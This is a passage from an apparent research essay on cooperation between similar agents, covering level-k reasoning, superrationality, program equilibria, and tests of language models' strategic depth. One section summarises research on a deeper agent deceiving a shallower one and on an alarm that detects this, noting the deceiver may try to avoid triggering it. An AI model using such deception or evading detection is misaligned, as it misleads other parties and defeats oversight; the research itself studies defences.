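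Larger groups need much more similarity if switching helps only when everyone else switches too. With $b$ at 0.9, one other player follows a switch 90% of the time, but 19 others all follow only 14% of the time if each does so independently. Kundu and colleagues use the concept to describe how language models behave and don't try to settle whether an ideal reasoner should think this way. A causal reasoner would take at any value of $b$.

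### Copying the level below

The agents described so far ignore anyone who reasons further than they do. But a deeper agent predicts their choices before making its own, so its choice may depend on theirs. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018) calls this ordering "logical time". A calculation that uses the result of another comes later in logical time, regardless of when either is done. On this view, the same game between players with less time to think is like an earlier round. An agent that plays only once could then use a strategy from repeated games, such as copying the other player's last move.

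If level 0 gives and each higher level copies the level below, then everyone gives, however deeply they reason. But agents may not keep to this rule, because an evidential agent gains from giving only if more than a third of the agents it might meet are peers or deeper agents whose choices follow from its own.

Suppose the agents know the true shares at τ = 1.5. Only 19% of agents are at level 3 or above, so a level-3 agent does better by taking. Deeper agents have even fewer agents copying them, so they take too. Level 2 now has no deeper agents copying it, and its peers are only 25% of agents, so it also takes. That leaves level 1, whose share of 33.5% is barely enough to justify giving. Cooperation unravels in much the same way in a repeated dilemma when the players know which round is the last. In the post, abramdemski also notes the more general difficulty that repeated games allow almost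 any outcome, including one in which both players nearly always take.

### Games that identical agents can't solve by levels

Similarity can help agents coordinate in the dilemma, but it makes coordination harder in games where they need to act differently from each other. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) imagines a letter that offers a billion dollars to 20 "leading rational thinkers", who can't contact each other. Each may ask for the prize. If exactly one asks, that person gets it. Otherwise, nobody does.

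Asking is free in Hofstadter's story, but suppose it costs $1. Level-0 agents ask half the time. A level-1 agent therefore puts the chance that all 19 others stay silent at 1 in 524,288. That makes asking worth about $1,907, so it asks. A level-2 agent expects everyone else to ask and saves its dollar. A level-3 agent expects nobody else to ask, and so it asks. If all 20 agents are at the same level, they either all ask or all stay silent, and nobody wins. (Without the cost, a level-2 agent would have no reason to prefer silence.)

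A mixture of levels doesn't help them, as it can when two firms consider entering a market with room for one. Exactly one of the 20 would have to ask, and at τ = 1.5 the chance of that is about 1 in 1.7 million. The chance is even lower in equilibrium if every player must use the same strategy, at about 1 in 75 million. Each player then asks 66% of the time, the rate at which the expected winnings from asking equal the cost.

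Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a 20-sided die and ask only if one particular number comes up. The chance that exactly one player asks is

$$20 \times \tfrac{1}{20} \times \left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^{19} \approx 38\%.$$

Each player has a 1.9% chance of winning, with an expected value of about $19 million. Identical programs could do this too, as long as their random numbers are independent, since two copies that start from the same random seed would make the same choice.

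A player whose roll comes up wrong still has a reason to ask, since asking wins 38% of the time if the others follow their dice. Hofstadter replies that a player who would ignore the die never really decided to follow it, and he imagines a button that rolls the die and irrevocably acts on the result. The button deals with weakness of will, but a causal reasoner would still rather ask outright than press it.

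The same problem arises with two players in any game where the choice alternates from one level to the next, such as the market-entry game. Two copies of one agent at the same depth always make the same choice there and earn nothing. If they instead choose a single probability of entering for both, the best is 50%. Half the time, exactly one of them enters, and each earns 1 on average, compared with 0.75 in the equilibrium where both use the same probability.

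Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, find that a small difference in computing power can help agents reach equilibrium. They measure power by the length of the repeating pattern of moves an agent produces, not by its depth of reasoning. Each agent commits to an endless sequence of moves and receives its average payoff. In matching pennies, suppose the matcher repeats heads, tails while the other agent repeats heads, tails, tails. Over six rounds, every move in the first pattern meets every move in the second exactly once, so each agent in effect faces a random opponent. The matcher wins half the time and could raise this to two thirds by always playing tails. As the patterns get longer, agents can choose them so that the gain from switching shrinks towards zero, provided the lengths stay slightly different.

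If the patterns have the same length, they line up round by round. Whichever agent wins no more than half the time could then switch to a pattern that wins every round, so the agents never settle. Li and Deng prove that slightly unequal agents can approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game as they grow more powerful, but that exactly equal agents can't in some games. The result for unequal agents depends on each using its full power. If agents may use shorter patterns and so appear weaker than they are, at least one agent in matching pennies can always win another third of the rounds by switching.

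Li and Deng hold the other agent's sequence fixed when they calculate what an agent could gain by switching, which is causal reasoning. In every round of the dilemma, agents that reason this way would take, whether or not their power was equal.

### Superrationality

The die roll is an example of what Hofstadter calls *superrationality*. A group is superrational if its members are rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on. Unlike a level-k agent, which assumes that the other players reason less deeply than it does, a superrational agent assumes that they all reason as it does.

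Hofstadter's argument starts from arithmetic. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 if they calculate correctly, though neither affects the other. If reasoning alone determines the right choice in a symmetric dilemma, it must determine the same choice for every rational player. They will then all cooperate or all defect, and since each prefers that all cooperate, they should cooperate. The players can reach this conclusion from the symmetry of their situation, without following the regress step by step.

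Hofstadter tried a version of the prisoner's dilemma on 20 friends. Each sent in one choice, which was played against each of the other 19. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors earned $1 each, while a defector who met a cooperator earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing. Universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57. Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate, but 14 defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. Universal defection would have paid everyone $19, more than the cooperators earned. Not all of the cooperators had followed his argument. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector.

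One defector, Scott Buresh, came close to superrationality. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and concluded that six or seven people would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting would pay him more. In effect, he used his own inclinations as the anchor and reasoned one step from there. He stopped treating himself as evidence about the others when he made his final choice. Hofstadter complained that others who calculated coolly would also defect.

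The weak point in Hofstadter's argument is the step from "we will all choose alike" to "so I should choose what is best for all of us". A causal reasoner can accept that all rational players choose alike and conclude that they all defect. Only someone who already treats their own choice as evidence about the others' choices has a reason to compare everyone cooperating with everyone defecting. According to LessWrong's *Superrationality*, Hofstadter also never published a full version of his theory, and his examples suggest reasoning, in symmetric games, as if you controlled the other player's policy. This principle gives no guidance for agents whose positions or abilities differ.

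Tim Chan, who wrote *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025), warned in a forum comment that other models may exploit a language model that cooperates merely because it expects them to reason similarly. In the dilemma, an agent that mistakes the other for a peer gives 3 and gets nothing.

### Reasons to stop early

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) describes agents that plan under uncertainty while modelling other agents that model them. If these beliefs about beliefs go on forever, no computer can calculate what the agent should do. The framework therefore limits them to a finite depth, building up from an agent that has beliefs only about its physical surroundings. This guarantees that the reasoning about other agents ends, but planning over a fixed number of time steps can still be extremely hard, and no general method can solve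 the problem when the number of time steps is unlimited.

Stopping early also saves a lot of computation. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) reports that an agent of this type that considers *M* models at each of *l* levels must solve on the order of *M* to the power *l* single-agent planning problems. With ten models per level, that is roughly 100 problems for two levels and 100,000 for five. The basic level-k model avoids this growth because it allows only one model per level.

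The extra depth may bring little benefit. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes tests by de Weerd and coauthors in which artificial agents played repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiated with each other. Reasoning more than two levels deep did not significantly help them. But those agents could learn from each other's earlier moves, which isolated agents can't do.

A finite-depth agent needs only a coarse model of the other agent, such as an anchor and a rough idea of how many levels to expect. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that agents that observe only a single number for how similar they are can reach the same cooperative outcomes as agents that can read each other's source code. But that number has to be credible, and agents with no contact would have to estimate it themselves.

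In some games, thinking further makes players worse off. Hofstadter describes one, invented by his friend Bob Wolf, in which 20 isolated people each have a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, they all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back seems obviously right until a player wonders whether one of the others might waver, notices that this thought is making them waver too, and realises that everyone else is probably having the same thought. Pressing then looks like the only safe choice. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and suspects that sharp reasoners succumb to it faster than "amiable slowpokes".

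Stopping the reasoning at a finite depth can prevent this slide. Suppose the level-0 anchor holds back 98% of the time. A level-1 agent then estimates a 68% chance that all 19 others hold back, which gives holding back an expected value of $681, so it doesn't press. Agents at every higher level expect the others to hold back, so they hold back too.

### The need for a shared anchor

That result depends on the anchor. Holding back is worth more than $100 only if the anchor holds back at least 88.6% of the time. An agent that assumes the anchor holds back 85% of the time will press the button, whatever its level, and one such agent leaves everyone who held back with nothing. If all the agents use the standard anchor, which presses half the time, they all press.

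Agents that can't communicate have no way to agree on an anchor, and reasoning through more steps doesn't reveal that their anchors differ. A developer who built all of them could solve this by giving them the same anchor. Otherwise they need something like a focal point, an assumption about unthinking behaviour that stands out to all of them.

### Misjudging deeper agents

A finite-depth agent can't represent an agent that reasons further than it does. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* that this leaves it open to manipulation. A deeper agent can work out what the shallower one will infer from each action and choose actions that create a false belief. More computing time won't help the shallower agent if its depth stays the same. To model the deeper agent, it would have to model itself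 as that agent sees it, which is outside its hierarchy.

Alon and colleagues propose an alarm as a partial remedy. The shallow agent compares the other agent's behaviour with what its model predicts. If they don't fit, it stops trusting the model and switches to a defensive policy, even if it doesn't understand how the other agent is deceiving it. One of their tests used a repeated game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The threat of rejection limits how much a deeper proposer can gain by deception, and they found that the alarm led to more equal outcomes. A deeper agent may know about the alarm and try to avoid setting it off, but this restricts what it can do.

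The alarm works only if the agent can observe the other's behaviour, and an agent that chooses once, with no contact, observes none before choosing. It could still allow for deeper agents in advance by giving some probability to opponents it can't model, but it would then have to guess what they do.

A shallow agent can make such a guess without retracing the deeper agent's reasoning. In the post, abramdemski suggests that agents can predict each other by learning what similar agents do in similar situations. If a powerful agent's decisions settle into a reliable pattern, a much weaker predictor can forecast them fairly well. Suppose a shallow agent gives when it forecasts that the deeper one will give, and takes otherwise. A deeper agent that reasons evidentially then does better by giving if the forecasts are right more than two thirds of the time. The shallow agent still needs a reason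 to give in return, because it gets 4 by taking from an agent that gives and only 3 by giving.

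## Programs that predict each other by simulation or proof

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that chooses their action, and the programs can read or run each other's code before they act. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program. Researchers proposed such games several times from 1984 on, and Moshe Tennenholtz named the equilibrium in 2004.

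In the example dilemma, where each player either takes 1 for itself or gives the other 3, a simple program can sustain giving. It gives if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise takes. If both players submit it, each earns 3. A player who submits anything else faces a program that takes, and so earns at most 1. But this equilibrium is fragile, because two programs that follow the same rule will take from each other if their code differs. In the interview on Filan's podcast AXRP, Oesterheld gives the example of one programmer writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writing the same rule with the two cases in the opposite order.

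A program is more robust if it responds to what the other program does rather than how it is written. It could run its opponent and copy the result. This works if only one player does it, because the other player then does best by submitting a program that gives. If both do it, each program simulates the other forever. Something has to stop the recursion, and in a program game we can calculate exactly the effect of each way of stopping it.

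### A fixed number of simulations

Suppose the depth-0 program always gives, and the depth-*n* program copies what its opponent does against the depth *n* − 1 version. If $F_n(X)$ is the depth-*n* program's action against a program $X$, then

$$F_0(X) = \text{give}, \qquad F_n(X) = X(F_{n-1}).$$

Any two of these programs give to each other. For example, when depth 2 plays depth 2, it does what depth 2 does against depth 1, which is what depth 1 does against depth 1, which is what depth 1 does against depth 0. Against depth 0, depth 1 does what depth 0 does against depth 0, which is to give. The depth-0 program serves as the anchor, as in a level-k model, but each higher program copies the action it predicts instead of best-responding to it as a level-k player would.

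The depth-*n* program never checks how its opponent behaves against depth *n* itself, so an opponent can exploit it by giving to depth *n* − 1 and taking from depth *n*. The depth-*n* program runs the opponent against depth *n* − 1, finds that it gives, and gives too. The opponent takes and earns 4 instead of 3.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) includes a case of this in a set of matches whose results it proves with the proof checker Lean. One program gives if its opponent gives to an unconditional giver, which makes it the depth-1 program. Its rival gives only to programs that give to both an unconditional giver and an unconditional taker. The rival gives to an unconditional giver, since an unconditional giver gives to everyone, so the depth-1 program gives to the rival. But the depth-1 program takes from unconditional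 takers, so the rival takes from it.

The top depth is like the last round of a dilemma that players repeat a known number of times. No round follows it, so nothing deters players from taking. A player who expects a rival program that takes from depth 10 does better to submit depth 9. The other player can then switch to a program that takes from depth 9, and so on down to depth 0, where both players take.

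The first player could try to hide the depth by drawing it at random. The rival can still read the depth of the program it faces, but can't tell whether that program is the real opponent or a simulation run by a program one step deeper. Taking from depth *n* therefore gains 1 if the real depth is *n* and loses 3 if it is *n* + 1, which benefits the rival only if depth *n* + 1 is less than a third as likely as depth *n*. If depths are drawn evenly from 1 to 100, the rival can safely take only from depth 100, which raises its average from 3 to 3.01. The cognitive hierarchy's Poisson distribution with τ = 1.5 has the same weakness. Depth 5 is only 30% as likely as depth 4, and the ratio keeps falling, so the rival gains by taking from depth 4 and above. The weakness disappears only if there is no maximum depth and each depth is at least a third as likely as the one before.

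### A random stopping point

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) achieves this with a single program. With a small probability ε, the program gives without examining its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies the result. If both players submit this program, each simulation can start another, but each also has probability ε of ending the chain by giving. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, and every program further up copies that move, so both players give every time.

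An unconditional taker earns 4 when the program gives blindly and 1 otherwise:

$$4\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon) = 1 + 3\varepsilon.$$

This is below 3 if ε is below 2/3. A rival that gives with probability $p$ earns $1 + 3\varepsilon + p(2 - 3\varepsilon)$, which is highest at $p = 1$ under the same condition. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, states the same limit for these payoffs and notes that the two players can use different values of ε.

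The rival that defeated the fixed cut can't exploit this program. The program contains no counter, so its simulated version is identical to the one in the real match, and a rival can't give to one and take from the other.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The simulations act as earlier rounds of a repeated game that has a chance ε of ending after each round. Since players never know that they have reached the last round, they can't reason backward from defection in that round to defection in every earlier one.

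A smaller ε gives better protection against takers but requires more computation. The expected number of nested simulations is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$:

| ε | Expected nested simulations | Taker's payoff | Program's payoff against a taker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

These are averages, and the length of a single chain varies a lot. At ε = 0.05, about one chain in 20 reaches 59 simulations or more. In the AXRP interview, Filan calls this back-and-forth wasteful, and Oesterheld largely agrees. He suggests that a clever compiler could detect the pattern and compute the result without running the whole chain.

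The program also gives to unconditional givers, which lowers its payoff by 1 each time. Oesterheld isn't sure how bad this is. If the opponent is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, giving is a waste. But someone who knows the theory may have drawn the unconditional giver from a random ladder of programs like the one above, and a deeper program on that ladder would punish anyone who takes from it. How to treat such an opponent depends on who is likely to have written it.

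### Three or more players

With two players, each program starts fewer than one new simulation on average, so the chain dies out. In a three-player game, a program that needs to know what both of the others do must start two simulations, and each of those may start two more. Let $h$ be the probability that this process ever ends. It ends if the program acts at once, or if both of its simulations end:

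$$h = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)h^2.$$

The equation for the probability that the programs halt has two solutions, 1 and $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prove in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that when $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this probability can't exceed the second solution. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the programs fail to halt about 95% of the time.

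Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids the explosion, and it works in some games, including a three-player version of the dilemma. It fails when players need to know who stopped cooperating first. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each either give 3 to everyone, themselves included, or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can fine one of them 3 and give the money to the other. Suppose player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it take the 8. Player 2 may have taken first, or it may have been punishing player 3 for taking in a deeper simulation. If player 1 guesses wrong, it fines the wrong player and gives the money to the one who took first.

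Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by making all the simulations stop together. Each program receives a long sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and finds the first one below ε. If that is the first number in the sequence, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates every player, including itself, and gives each the same sequence with some numbers removed from the front. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.03. The program runs everyone on the sequence starting at 0.03, where they all act immediately, and on the sequence starting at 0.31, where they can use the results from 0.03. It then chooses its own action based on both rounds. No branch can continue past 0.03, so the process always ends.

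The number of simulations still grows quickly. If the first number below ε is the twentieth, a program in a three-player game makes 4¹⁹ − 1 calls, or about 275 billion. Only 57 of these calls are different, three for each of the 19 earlier rounds. Cooper and colleagues show that without storing results, the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs halt with probability 1. With storage, it is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, as long as the programs' decision rules run quickly.

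Cooper and colleagues prove a *folk theorem* for these programs when all the players receive the same random sequence. Any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating are then possible in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the others could hold them down to by punishing them. In the example dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by taking, so any achievable pair of payoffs is possible if both are above 1. For example, one player could give every time and the other only 60% of the time, which yields 1.8 and 3.4. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about such results because they allow many bad outcomes as well as good ones and don't show which of them players will reach.

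The theorem also requires all players to use the same ε and the same source of random numbers. Programs with different values of ε still halt, but their simulations no longer correspond to one repeated game.

Without a shared sequence, each program uses its own random numbers in its simulations, so the programs may simulate different histories. One might simulate a history where a player takes, and start punishing, while another simulates one where everyone gives. This matters most when punishment requires two players to act together. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates who get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. If one cheats, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. Two pirates can force a split of 9 each if they both hire a lawyer, but one lawyer isn't enough to stop a cheat.

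Suppose pirate 1 cheats three quarters of the time, using a private random number to decide when. The other two can each independently detect this at most three quarters of the time, so both hire lawyers at most 56% of the time. Pirate 1 then averages at least 10.75, which beats the 10 from cooperating. If the other two respond by cheating instead, pirate 1 still averages at least 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no programs that rely purely on simulation can sustain full cooperation here, except those that punish by refusing to halt. Their folk theorem still holds, for payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently, when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as it is in the example dilemma.

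### Searching for a proof

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do without running it. One such program searches every proof of up to *k* characters for one showing that its opponent gives to it. It gives if it finds one and takes otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, this program never gives to an opponent that takes.

When two of these programs meet, both find a proof and both give if *k* is large enough. This happens even though each program's proof that the other gives seems to depend on the other finding a proof that the first gives, and so on until both searches run out and both programs take. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none of them got it right at first.

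The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. In its original form, the theorem states that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs give. If a short enough proof of P exists, both programs find it and give, which makes P true. This implication follows from the programs' code, so the theorem applies and P is provable.

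The original theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, so Critch had to show that the argument still works with a limit. His proof uses a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof of at most *g* characters, then both programs give." Here *g* is much smaller than *k*. Suppose the sentence has such a proof. The system can then also prove that it has one, and the two proofs together show that both programs give. If *g* is small enough compared with *k*, the combined proof fits within *k* characters, so the programs find it and give. So if the sentence has a proof of at most *g* characters, both programs give. This is what the sentence states, so the argument proves it. Because *k* and *g* appear in the argument only as digits, its length grows much more slowly than *g*. For a large enough *k*, it fits within *g* characters. The sentence therefore has a short enough proof,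 and both programs give.

The two limits can differ, and so can the programs. Critch proves that any two programs that give whenever they find a suitable proof will give to each other once both limits pass some threshold. These programs have finite resources, but they have no depth 0 and no hierarchy of levels. Each can reason about an opponent with the same limit as its own, so finite computing power doesn't force an agent to rule out opponents with as much computing power as it has.

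*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, a post, gives a less circular explanation of why fair players cooperate. It defines *betrayal* as taking from someone despite a proof that they give. A fair player takes only if it can't rule out that its opponent will betray it. Betrayal requires taking, so a fair player with a proof that its opponent gives can rule out betrayal, and it gives too. A fair player therefore never betrays anyone, and two players who can each prove that the other is fair both give. According to the post, showing that this definition of fairness is equivalent to the usual one requires Löb's theorem.

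What a program tries to prove matters as much as the anchor does in a level-k model. Suppose a program instead searches for a proof that its opponent takes, then takes if it finds one and gives otherwise. The same logic leads two copies of this program to take from each other. Duclaux and colleagues also showed that when this program meets the original, the original takes and this one gives. Swapping "give" and "take" turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. The original never gives to a taker, so it must be the one that takes.

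Critch thinks that such programs pose a problem for causal reasoning. If two of them run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, neither printout affects the other. Yet if the first program correctly proves that the second gives, the second can't print "take", even though it seems that it could gain by doing so. The conflict is smaller for the person who submits the program. Changing the code changes what the other program can prove, so even someone who reasons causally has a reason to submit a program that gives.

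Programs with quite different cuts can also cooperate. Oesterheld shows that the random-cut program and the proof-searching program give to each other. A more cautious program, designed to take from unconditional givers, may not give to the random-cut program. It gives only if it can also prove that its opponent takes from an unconditional taker with at least some required probability. The random-cut program gives to an unconditional taker with probability ε, so if ε is 0.05, it takes with probability 95%. The cautious program then gives if it requires 90%, but takes if it requires 99%.

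### Running costs and failures of recognition

Critch's result guarantees that the search succeeds for large enough limits, but the search may still be impractical because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues proved what their proof-searching programs would do instead of running them.

The equilibrium can fail if searching or simulating reduces a player's payoff even slightly. If both players submit programs that search or simulate, either could avoid that reduction by submitting a program that always gives, which earns the same 3. The other player could then earn 4 by taking.

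In 2026, *A failed solution to open-source game theory* described an attempt to avoid nested simulation by testing whether an opponent is "nice", meaning it won't exploit a program it expects to cooperate. The first version of the test runs the opponent against an unconditional giver. An opponent that can read code can easily cheat by recognising the test and behaving well only during it. The second version replaces every simulation of the tester in the opponent's code with the answer "give", then checks whether the edited program could still take.

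The second test correctly approves the random-cut program, but two problems remain. First, when two copies of the tester meet, neither contains a direct simulation of the other to replace, so neither can approve the other and both take. Second, suppose the tester meets a program that simulates its opponent for one second, copies the result if it gets one, and takes if time runs out. The tester correctly classifies this program as nice and gives, but if the tester needs more than a second to decide, the program takes. According to the post, the same program can also time out against the random-cut program.

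Proof-based programs also have a version of this problem. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is one particular program, takes if it finds one, and otherwise gives. Against Critch's program, the search fails, so it gives. Critch's program gives in return only if it can prove, within its own limit, that a search with the same limit fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof fits within that limit. If it doesn't, Critch's program takes from an opponent that gives.

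Duclaux and colleagues use a short paradox to show that programs can't always prove such failures within the limit. Suppose a program searches for a proof that it takes against its own copy, gives if it finds one, and takes if it doesn't. No correct proof can exist within the limit, because finding it would make the program give. So the search fails and the program takes. If the system could always prove the result of a failed search within the same limit, it could prove that the program takes, which contradicts the fact that no such proof exists.

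Cooperation can still emerge in a varied population despite these failures. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which kinds that earned more became more common. They subtracted 1 from each payoff in the example dilemma. Mutual taking was still an equilibrium, yet every simulated population ended in full cooperation. This result rests on an assumption about matches whose outcomes are unproved, like the one above. Under the opposite assumption, about 96% of populations reached full cooperation.

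### When the code is hidden

All of these programs have access to their opponent's real code. Oesterheld expects that in practice players usually won't see all of their opponent's code, and may have good reasons to keep their own secret. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only partial information about their opponent, such as which family of models it belongs to. In their experiments with the dilemma, more information generally led to more cooperation.

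They also prove when partial information is useless. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. The opponent can't reward giving or punish taking, because it can't detect the switch. If players don't randomise over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are then the ordinary equilibria of the original game, so in the dilemma both players take.

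Agents that have no contact cannot see each other's code. Such an agent can still run simulations or search for proofs, but only about a program it has guessed, and its guess stays the same whatever the other agent really is. In the dilemma, giving beats taking only if $p - q$ is above one third, where $p$ is the chance that the other player gives if this one gives, and $q$ is the chance that the other player gives if this one takes. Against the random-cut program, $p$ is 1 and $q$ is ε, so giving is better only if ε is below two thirds. Isolated agents cannot calculate $p - q$ from code, so an evidential reasoner has to estimate it from how similar the agents seem.

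## Experiments with language models

Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can easily end up facing an exact copy of themselves that they can't contact. To predict what a model would do then, we need to know how many steps of reasoning about another player it can carry out, and how many it uses when nobody tells it what the other player is like. Depth of reasoning isn't enough, though, because a model that reasons ten steps without a mistake may still treat its copy's choice as fixed, and so take the 1 in the dilemma where each player either takes 1 or gives the other 3.

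### How many steps a model can follow

A game can be used to measure a player's depth of reasoning only if each depth leads to a different choice. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out that an earlier test of language models used a game that doesn't meet this condition. In the game's simplest form, two players each claim items from a pool, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than the pool holds. The best response to any claim is to claim the rest. Level 1 therefore claims whatever level 0 leaves, and level 2 claims the same amount as level 0, so a player's choice can't show whether they are reasoning at level 0 or level 2.

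Zhang and Sarkar used four games in which each level from 0 to 9 makes a different choice. Three are adapted from known games. In the first, players request 50 to 70 instead of 11 to 20, and the main bonus goes to a player who requests exactly two less than the other. The second is an auction in which the loser also pays, and in the third, two players demand shares of a prize. In these three games, the right choice changes by the same amount at almost every level, so a model could find it by following the pattern instead of reasoning about the other player.

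The fourth game, Ring 11–20, prevents this. Five players sit in a ring, and each receives the number they request, from 1 to 20. A request exactly 3 below the left neighbour's earns an extra 10, and one exactly 7 above the right neighbour's earns an extra 3. Level 0 requests 20, level 1 requests 17, level 2 requests 14 and level 3 requests 11. Level 4 requests 18 instead of subtracting 3 again, because 18 pays 21 with the smaller bonus, while 8 pays only 18 with the larger one. The requests from level 0 to level 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, and level 10 returns to 20.

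The experiment tested four models from 2026 at ten depths. In one condition, the prompt stated the opponent's level. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices and had to infer the level from them. Those choices included random errors, and the table gives results for the least noisy version:

| Game | Level stated: Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level stated: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Level inferred: all four models |
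| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modified 11–20 | 89–91% | 49% | 81–91% |
| Auction | 88–93% | 54% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 84–88% | 49% | 1–3% |
| Ring 11–20 | 71–87% | 41% | 55–66% |

Given the opponent's level, three of the models can usually follow a chain of reasoning far longer than the two or three steps typical of people, although Gemma did worse at the last two depths. The prompt helped a lot by describing how opponents at levels 0 to 3 think and, for higher levels, by defining level 0 and explaining that each level best-responds to the one below. The test therefore shows that models can carry out the procedure, but not whether they would come up with it themselves.

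Sonnet scored low because it miscounted the steps of reasoning. Its choice was within one level of the right one at least 91% of the time in every game. Zhang and Sarkar had another model extract the chain of choices from Sonnet's written reasoning, and found that the individual best responses were correct but the chain had the wrong number of steps. For example, a level-5 opponent in the modified 11–20 game requests 60, so the right request is 58. A player whose chain is one step short expects the opponent to request 62 and therefore requests 60, earning 60 instead of 82. The problem began at the depth where the prompt switched from describing the opponent to naming its level, so the wording may be part of the cause.

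The sharp drop when models had to infer the level looks more serious, but I don't think the 1–3% measures their reasoning.

Zhang and Sarkar counted a choice as correct if it was the best response to the opponent's ideal choice, but the opponents often chose something else. In the demand game, both players get what they ask for if the demands add up to 20 or less. Otherwise, the lower demand earns 80% of its value and the higher one earns nothing. Under the formula that generated the past choices, a level-1 opponent demands its ideal 19 only 41% of the time, and nearly always demands less the rest of the time. Against such an opponent, the "correct" demand of 18 earns 5.9 on average, while a demand of 15 earns 10.5.

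The same calculation for the auction shows that, against a level-1 opponent, the "correct" bid of 2 earns 7.4 and a bid of 3 earns 8.1. This fits the models' bids, 78% to 90% of which were within one level of the "correct" one. In the modified 11–20 game, a level-1 opponent makes its ideal choice 96% of the time, so allowing for errors makes little difference. Even there, 64 of 80 choices at the greatest depth went back to the starting request of 70, which Zhang and Sarkar count as a failure. But given that opponent's errors, a request of 70 earns 70, slightly more than the 68.3 earned by the "correct" request of 50.

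Some of the mistakes do seem real. Against level-0 opponents, the models reasoned several steps too far, even when they had identified the opponent correctly. The models also did better in trials where their written reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about them. DeepSeek's reasoning included this in 66% of trials, and its choice was correct in 21% of those trials and 10% of the rest.

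### How far models choose to reason

A model that can follow ten steps still has to decide where to stop. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models available in October 2025 play the two-thirds guessing game. Each played 50 times against humans, 50 times against "other AI models" and 50 times against "AI models like you". These are the median guesses of six of them:

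| Model | Humans | Other AI models | AI models like you |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |

The three oldest models in the table look like textbook players at levels 0, 1 and 2, and they play the same way against any opponent. Most of the newer models adjust their guesses to the opponent. Of the 28 models, 23 guessed significantly lower against other AI models than against humans, and 12 of those 23 had a median guess of 0 against AI models. Their depth of reasoning therefore depends on what they expect of the opponent, as it did for many of Alaoui and Penta's students.

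A guess of about 20 is reasonable against people, since the target was 24.5 in Nagel's sessions and between 13 and 17 in the newspaper contests. Models may still slightly overestimate how far people reason. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an experiment by Alekseenko and coauthors in which models guessed about 18 while people averaged about 37, which would put the target near 25.

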